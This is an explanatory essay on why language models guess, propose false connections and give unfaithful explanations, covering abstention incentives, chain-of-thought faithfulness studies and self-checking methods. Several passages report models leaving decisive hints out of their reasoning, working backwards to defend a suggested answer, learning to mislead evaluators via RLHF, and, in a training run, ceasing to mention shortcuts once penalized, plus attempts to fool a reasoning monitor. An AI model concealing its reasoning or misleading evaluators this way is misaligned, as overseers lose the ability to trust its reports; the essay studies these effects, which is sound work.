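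Grading can influence models because developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and model versions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how this could discourage an improvement. They had four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and withhold an answer whenever the two attempts were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut correct ones from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

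They also compared two OpenAI models on the same questions. The table adds the score each would get with a penalty of 3, although neither model was told about a penalty.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 | 0 |
| No answer | 2.6 | 63.2 | 100 |
| Score with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 | 0 |

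o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it almost entirely stopped abstaining. It got 5.8 more questions right per 100 and 55.9 more wrong. Roughly nine in ten of the guesses it had withheld were therefore wrong, so its abstentions had been a useful sign that it was likely to be wrong.

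GPT-5-mini is also a problem for the theory, because OpenAI trained it to abstain on most of these questions while the popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Benchmarks give developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but developers can still choose to train models that abstain.

Unlike "I don't know", "there is no pattern" is a claim about the data, so an answer key can mark it correct. If a fifth of the series in a training set were random and labeled that way in the key, ordinary right-or-wrong grading would reward a model for answering "random" whenever that was the most likely answer, even without a penalty for wrong answers. A model learns never to give that answer when every series in its training set has a pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest a similar cause for a result in one family of models, where training on example answers made the models worse at abstaining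 when a question lacked essential information. They suspect that the examples included too few questions of that kind.

### Telling a model the penalty, or training it with one

Models often guess even when told that wrong answers will be penalized, which suggests that expecting right-or-wrong grading isn't their only reason for guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions. The prompts stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and asked the models to maximize their score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

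In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models had to state their confidence and then choose whether to answer. Adding a sentence that explicitly told them to use this confidence to avoid the penalty changed almost nothing.

The newer models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues responded better to changes in the scoring. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often when abstaining earned more credit, but not often enough. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

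The two studies' results may differ partly because of the type of question and the age of the models. Kalai and colleagues asked for obscure facts, while Mohamadi and colleagues mostly set problems to solve. Looking for a connection seems more like solving a problem, so Mohamadi and colleagues' less encouraging result may be the better guide.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tested the theory more directly by changing the reward during training. They trained small Qwen models with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the model trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25% and lowered the share of correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced it to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. On logic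 puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 never answered.

This is strong evidence that rewards affect how willing a model is to guess, but it doesn't show that public benchmarks gave commercial models the habit of guessing. Also, all the mathematics problems had answers, so the models learned to admit that they couldn't find a solution, which is different from learning that one may not exist.

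Ideally, users could set the penalty themselves, since brainstorming and fraud investigation call for different thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes similar trouble in other researchers' earlier attempts.

### Does reasoning training make it worse?

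Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them on mathematics and programming problems, using a program that checks each final answer and rewards only correct ones. If rewards matter as much as the Qwen experiments suggest, this training should make models less willing to abstain.

The evidence mostly supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers and then on preferred answers mostly made the models abstain more often, except on questions with missing information. The last stage, which rewarded correct answers, made them abstain less often.

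They also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average and did worse even in mathematics and science, their specialty. But both had learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning, not through rewards of their own, so Tülu 3 is a better test of the effect of rewards.

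Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but didn't make it better at abstaining, and on one dataset made it worse. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. Sometimes s1.1 made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it. Similarly, o3 proposed rules for the random series that it rejected when grading them.

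Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same weakness in open models from six families, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. When a task called for abstention, the models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the opposite was true of the ordinary versions.

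People abstained more reliably than the reasoning models did, but the comparison favors people. The 83 people in the analysis had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to point out, without being prompted, that a question could not be definitively answered.

Reasoning doesn't have to cause this damage. When Tsvilodub and colleagues penalized reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether information was missing, abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the models kept their ability to answer other questions. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and it declined to answer 63% of the factual questions. In the original experiment with random series, the three reasoning models answered "random" between 14% and 28% of the time, while GPT-4.1 did so 5% of the time and Llama 3.3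 never did. These models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that reasoning helped, but it is evidence against a general rule that reasoning models are more prone to false patterns.

### Pleasing the user

Developers also have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to be more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who asks for a hidden link would probably rather get an intriguing one than hear that there is none. If raters feel the same way, the model learns to supply links.

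*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists training on human feedback as one cause of overconfidence because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. But the evidence on abstention partly conflicts with this. In Tülu 3, training on preferred answers tended to increase abstention. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier findings that training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories, which are a kind of false connection.

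Pressure from a user doesn't always make a model agree. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how four models responded when an earlier message had asserted an answer and the evidence was neutral. When the message came from a user who insisted on the answer, abstention rose by 41 percentage points for gpt-oss and 21 for Qwen3.5. It hardly changed for Gemma and stayed near zero for Nemotron. If the models simply tended to agree with users, abstention would have fallen. But the insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and "I can't confirm that" counted as abstaining, so the request may have caused the increase.

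A confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered abstention by 32 points for Gemma and 7 for gpt-oss. A model may therefore be less likely to withdraw a connection that already appears in the conversation as its own.

Sycophancy remains a plausible reason for a model to support a user's favorite theory, but its role in producing links that nobody has suggested is much less certain. Researchers could test that role directly by asking the same model, before and after training on human approval, to find connections in random data.

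### A hundred matches by chance

A model that can state many facts can find something in common between almost any two subjects. Suppose it can state 1,000 facts about each subject, and that a random pair of facts, one from each, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. That gives 1,000,000 pairs, so we should expect 100 matches even if the subjects are unrelated. The user will probably see only the most striking one.

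A chance match can look very impressive. A coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance in any particular pair should turn up once, on average, among a million pairs. If the pairs were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 63%. Facts about a subject tend to overlap, so matches cluster, which lowers the chance of finding at least one but doesn't change the expected number.

People have long found such connections without a computer. Voters elected Abraham Lincoln to Congress in 1846 and to the presidency in 1860, and John F. Kennedy to the same offices in 1946 and 1960. A vice president named Johnson succeeded each of them. These facts are true, but two presidents' lives contain enough dates and names for some to match by chance.

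Doubling what the model knows about both subjects gives 400 expected matches instead of 100. Ten subjects form 45 pairs, which gives 4,500 matches at 100 per pair. Unrelated subjects would almost certainly produce a match too, so finding one barely changes the odds that a real connection exists. Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons can allow for this, but only if someone knows roughly how many possibilities the model had.

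The arithmetic is sound, but it is unclear how much it contributes to models' actual mistakes. The o3 and o4-mini models, which explained random numbers with tarot and telephone codes, produced a wider variety of such ideas than the other models Ishikawa and colleagues tested. This would be expected if broad knowledge supplied the material. But those two were also better than the others at admitting or avoiding false patterns once they were allowed to answer "random", so having more material doesn't necessarily lead to more errors.

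A model doesn't need to know about a subject to claim a false connection, either. The models that Carro and colleagues tested also overrated invented medicines, which they had no facts about. Coincidences probably matter most when a user asks an open-ended question about two well-documented subjects and leaves the model to decide what counts as a match.

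## Does the model's explanation show where the guess came from?

A model's explanation often doesn't show where its guess came from. When a model explains why it linked two things, it is claiming a second connection, between the guess and its cause. This claim can be false for a similar reason to the first, since a plausible cause is usually easy to find. Psychologists noticed this problem in people decades before language models could give reasons.

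### Stockings and swapped photographs

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

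In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected word doubled from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason, although nearly all could still recall them. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

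Some of those reasons may have been true. If 10% of students would have given the expected word anyway, about half of those who gave it after the cue didn't need the cue. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that something else may often have mattered more than the cue, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments show that a group's reasons left something out, but not which individuals were wrong.

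Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by observing their own thinking. In one experiment that supports this well, students read an upsetting passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. But 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so those who had were no better at judging its effect than those who were guessing.

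Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of 354 such trials. Including trials where people later said they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%.

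Raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices, so a listener in this experiment could not have used the speaker's confidence to pick out the false ones. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so they couldn't have explained the original choice. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. The experiment tested quick judgments of taste with nothing at stake, and people may well know more about why they made a decision they had thought through.

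### Hints that go unmentioned

A reasoning model writes out its reasons before it answers, which might make them seem more trustworthy than reasons given afterwards. Researchers call this written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually can't observe that directly, so they add something to the prompt to influence the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

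*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models' answers changed in response to cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, that did not appear in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint. They found that when a hint influenced the answer, it was acknowledged in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

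Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong option. If the answer switched to that option, Young counted the hint as the cause. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint.

Five written hints switched 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have switched. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. The table also gives results from a looser method that counted any telltale phrase as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

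| Hint | Answers switched | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (looser method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Of these, the professor's opinion is probably the most like a user suggesting a connection and asking whether the model agrees. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but by Sonnet's judgment they acknowledged relying on the opinion only a little over half the time. Without that acknowledgment, a reader could easily mistake the reasoning for an independent assessment that happened to agree with the professor.

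The 35.5% in the top row may be too low, because answers can also change by chance between two runs, and then there is no influence to acknowledge. Young tried a sixth hint that only moved the wrong option to the first position, and 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If as many answers switched by chance in the top row, the hint caused only 464 of the 650 changes, and the reasoning could have acknowledged it in up to half of those.

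The rates also depend heavily on the test. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39%, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, and Young found 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the higher figure. Comparisons within one study are safer. In Chua and Evans's test, the ordinary DeepSeek model described the cue's influence only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1, so training a model to reason seems to help a great deal on this test.

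Many users read only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and omit most of the reasoning, whether or not it involves a hint.

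### Opposite questions with the same answer

Users rarely include a stolen answer key in their prompts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in questions without hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times, in separate conversations.

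One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, its reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it correctly answered no. When it was asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and it wrongly answered no again. Each argument looks reasonable to someone who sees only that one. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

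Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general lean toward yes or no on that kind of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on its reasoning. All of these models are now old. The strict criteria probably miss milder cases, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often explanations are misleading.

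Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it was allowed to reason for longer. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens (pieces of words), it declined to answer 27.1% of the questions at least once. With a limit of 64,000, that fell to 6.5%, and it made up reasons for a yes or a no on some of the questions it had previously declined.

A model could produce this pattern without fitting reasons to a conclusion, because rewording a question might make it recall different facts that lead it to a different answer. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the typical model gave inconsistent facts but otherwise argued the same way, which fits that explanation. But in about 18%, it used the same facts and changed the argument, which different recall can't explain.

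*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used probes, which are simple programs that read a model's internal activity. It found evidence that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work by Cox in which changing a model's answer led it to make up facts to support the new one.

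In 2025 Anthropic traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku led to which others as it solved problems. According to the news article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, researchers gave the model a hard problem with a suggested solution and asked it to double-check. The solution was wrong, but the model defended it in its written reasoning, and the trace showed that it had worked backwards from that solution. Without a suggested solution, the model described using a calculator, but the trace showed that it had guessed. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens. The first is worrying for anyone who asks a model to confirm a suspected link, because the model may work backwards from the link in steps that look like a check.

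### When written reasoning is informative

Most of these tests use short questions that a model can often answer without writing anything down. In a long calculation, however, the model needs its earlier written steps to work out the later ones. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) edited models' reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, and checked whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on what they had written on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others.

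The evaluation group METR (2025) describes a later study by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which found that reasoning is more faithful when the task can't be done without it. In one experiment, models had to solve a hard science problem while making their reasoning look as though it concerned a different science. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed to fool the model monitoring them. A model that has to write out the steps to solve a problem can't easily write something unrelated instead.

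Some researchers also think the hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, because any written account has to compress what happened. That is fair when the hint had only a minor influence, but even a compressed account should normally mention a hint that decided the answer.

Models probably need written reasoning to find some connections but not others. To find which two of 300 invoices share a bank account, a model may need to write down what it has compared, so its notes are likely to be informative. But it may conclude in a single step that two poems express the same grief, and produce its reasons afterward. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested open-ended connections.

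Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is better for discounting an answer than for confirming it. This seems true of connections too. If a model writes that it can't find a real pattern but will offer something anyway, that is a strong reason to reject the connection it offers. A neat argument that expresses no doubts is only weak evidence for the connection.

Even this use depends on how developers train the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) also affected the written reasoning. According to the figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%.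 The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Training a model to stop writing "I'm not sure this link is real" might likewise remove the sentence but leave the habit of offering doubtful links.

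### Testing the claim and the explanation separately

A connection can be true even if the model made up its explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. Its reasoning contained no such examination, but its answer, that only *n* = 1 works, is correct. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step invalid.

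Accurate facts do not make a claim true either, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's second answer about the river and the salt flat shows. The claim and the explanation therefore need different tests. Suppose a model says that one person wrote two anonymous letters because both misspell "receive" in the same way. An investigator needs other evidence about who wrote the letters to test that claim, but can test the explanation by correcting the spelling and asking again in a new conversation. If the model still links the letters, the misspelling was not essential to its guess, though one person may still have written both. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends changing a supposed cause in this way and checking whether the answer changes before treating written reasoning as an account of how a model works.

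Where a guess came from still affects how strong it is as evidence. If a model would endorse 90% of a user's true suggestions and 80% of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that a suggestion is true by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Odds of 1 to 49 would rise to about 1 to 44. An explanation that leaves out the user's suggestion makes this agreement look like much stronger evidence. This also matters when deciding what to show a second checker.

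### Explanations that persuade people

People who judge a model's work often have little besides its explanation to go on. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained with human feedback to answer questions and write programs. It concludes that a model trained on an imperfect reward learns to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it is wrong. The models in the study are now old, but the incentive to persuade remains wherever developers reward approval without knowing whether the answer is right.

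The same study also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. People who rely on explanations can therefore reject true answers as well as accept false ones, and they might reject a real connection because the model justified it clumsily.

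Producing many candidates and keeping the one that seems best makes this worse. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that when a system generates thousands of solutions, the one it selects may be the most misleading, because polished but incorrect reasoning can dominate the pool. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 proposed connections are real. If persuasiveness is unrelated to truth, the most persuasive connection has a 2% chance of being real, the same as one picked at random. If training has made the false ones more persuasive, the chance is lower.

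## Can a model check its own guess?

A model can catch some of its own mistakes, but it is least likely to catch the ones it makes every time. A self-check takes little compute but adds no evidence, so it can help only when the model can work out something it left out of its first answer. For example, o3 did this when it rejected many of its own rules for random numbers.

People usually have a model check its own guess by asking how confident it is, repeating the request and comparing the answers, or asking it to revise its answer.

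### Asking how sure it is

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a method called P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, and the researchers treat the probability of (A) as the model's confidence in its answer.

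A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone isn't enough to filter out wrong answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of how well a score separates the two is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

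Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. When their largest model assigned an answer a probability above 50% of being true, the answer was far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% unless the prompt included examples of answers with correct verdicts. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

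Models also tended to find their own answers more plausible, which made self-evaluation harder. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion. Kadavath and colleagues also replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above." The largest model chose it too rarely, even after 20 examples, and its accuracy fell. The models are now very old, but the test is still relevant because "there is no real connection here" is the same kind of answer as "none of the above."

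Results for newer models vary a lot. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated and tended to be underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated, and newer models were not always better. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.81 for the open model Qwen3 30B on seven benchmarks, so its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But calibration remained poor, particularly in models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

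Thinking for longer doesn't reliably help. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after solving a problem. On logic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially less calibrated after solving the problem than before.

High confidence is of little use if nearly every answer gets it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports GPT-5.6-sol's confidence in its answers to research-style questions. In one set of 123 answers, the model rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100 for 118, and about 96 of those were right. Only one of the other five was right. Discarding every answer rated below 90 would remove 4 of the 26 wrong answers and 1 of the 97 right ones, raising the share of right answers from 79% to 81%. By the measure used earlier for checkers, a rating of 90 or more multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only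 about 1.2. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was better calibrated.

These models also answered most of the questions correctly, but they may not be right about most of the connections they propose. A model could be well calibrated on questions and badly overconfident about connections. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would get a trivia question right. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poor on other tasks, where the models mostly underestimated themselves. Before using stated confidence to filter connections, it makes sense to test it on connections already known to be real or false.

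### Asking again and comparing the answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Those answers should agree when the model has learned the fact in question and vary when it is making something up.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned this idea into a method for finding invented facts. They had GPT-3 write a passage about a person, then 20 more about the same person. For each sentence in the first passage, a model judged whether each of the other 20 passages supported it. A "yes" scored 0, a "no" scored 1, and anything else scored 0.5. The average was the sentence's inconsistency score, so a sentence with 5 "yes" answers and 15 "no" answers would score 0.75.

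They tested this on 238 passages in which human annotators had found something wrong with 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Ranking sentences by consistency tended to put the accurate ones near the top, with an average precision of 67%, compared with 27% for a random order. Four extra passages worked nearly as well as 20 for ranking whole passages by accuracy. Comparing GPT-3's sentences with the opening of the person's real Wikipedia article instead raised the average precision to 73%.

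Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, which makes disagreement hard to measure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this in three steps. They sample several answers to one question. They then put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. Finally, they measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the semantic entropy is the sum over all groups:

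semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the calculation is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Other splits give these values:

| How ten answers fall into groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
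| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.30 |

An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the 7, 2, 1 split, although its most common answer has less support. Semantic entropy measures how scattered the answers are, so someone deciding whether to trust the most common answer should also look at its share of the answers.

Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy and P(True) to predict which answers were wrong, with ten samples per question. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the average AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.70 for P(True). The models were early open ones such as Llama 2, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller now.

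Grouping is harder for connections than for short facts. Even with facts, the method once treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. With connections, the opposite error, treating different answers as the same, may be more serious. "Both reports show a fear of change" and "both reports are anxious about the future" could easily end up in one group. Vaguer connections will seem more alike, so their entropy will be lower.

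### When the same mistake comes back every time

If a model proposes the same false pattern in all ten samples, the samples form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten samples gave the same correct answer. The method therefore scores the false pattern as certain.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, where a model gives one answer on one run and a different one on the next. (They call these errors confabulations, although the word more often refers to made-up explanations.) They warn that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

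Sampling a model repeatedly can only expose errors that depend on chance, and false connections may often be systematic. Each sample comes from the same model in response to the same request, so if the wording implies that a pattern exists, it can mislead the model every time. In Carro and colleagues' 1,000 cases, GPT-4o Mini never gave a useless medicine the correct rating of 0. If it had been asked repeatedly whether such a medicine had any effect, its answers would probably have agreed, wrongly, that it did.

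Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36–0.54 on the consistent ones. Much of that drop follows from the definition of a consistent error, since semantic entropy relies on samples disagreeing. The drop for P(True) is more informative because P(True) doesn't rely on agreement. Its AUROC fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

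They also found that larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. If this holds for today's models, repeated sampling misses a growing share of the mistakes that remain.

Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the answers that Qwen3 models gave with and without written reasoning. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems, that chance rose from 30% to 49%.

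But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. When Althoubi took the most common of the eight answers, the two effects roughly canceled out, so voting still helped. When a reasoning model does make a mistake, repeated samples are less likely to reveal it, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was reliably better than a plain majority vote.

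Agreement can be weak evidence on hard questions. Althoubi cites a result by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because Ding's data came from students who ran the model separately and didn't record its version. Shuffling the answer options cut the majority's accuracy from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from the options' order, much as position influenced the shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings.

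Comparing samples can also discard real connections. A real but unusual connection may appear in only one sample out of ten, while an obvious but false one appears in all of them. A filter that keeps what the samples share will then keep only the false one.

### Asking the model to revise

A user can tell the model to look for mistakes in its guess and answer again, instead of scoring it. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes its own answer, rewrites it and repeats the process. Huang and colleagues challenged such methods the same year, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Huang's group showed that models frequently failed to improve on reasoning problems without outside feedback. Some of the earlier gains had depended on access to the correct answers. That access is a large advantage, because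 a model that revises only answers known to be wrong can't spoil a right one.

A real user doesn't know which answers are wrong, so revision can do both good and harm. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measures them separately. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. Call them *r* and *h*, and let *a* be the model's accuracy before revision. A share 1 − *a* of the answers start out wrong, and revision fixes *r* of those. A share *a* start out right, and revision spoils *h* of those. So:

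change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy *a* equals *r*/(*r* + *h*), where *r* is the recovery rate and *h* is the harm rate. With a recovery rate of 35% and a harm rate of 5%, that is 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. At these rates, revision raises a model's accuracy if it starts below that level and lowers it if it starts above.

| Accuracy before revision | Fixed per 1,000 answers | Spoiled per 1,000 answers | Change in accuracy |
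|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 140 | 30 | +11 points |
| 80% | 70 | 40 | +3 points |
| 87.5% | 43.75 | 43.75 | 0 |
| 95% | 17.5 | 47.5 | −3 points |

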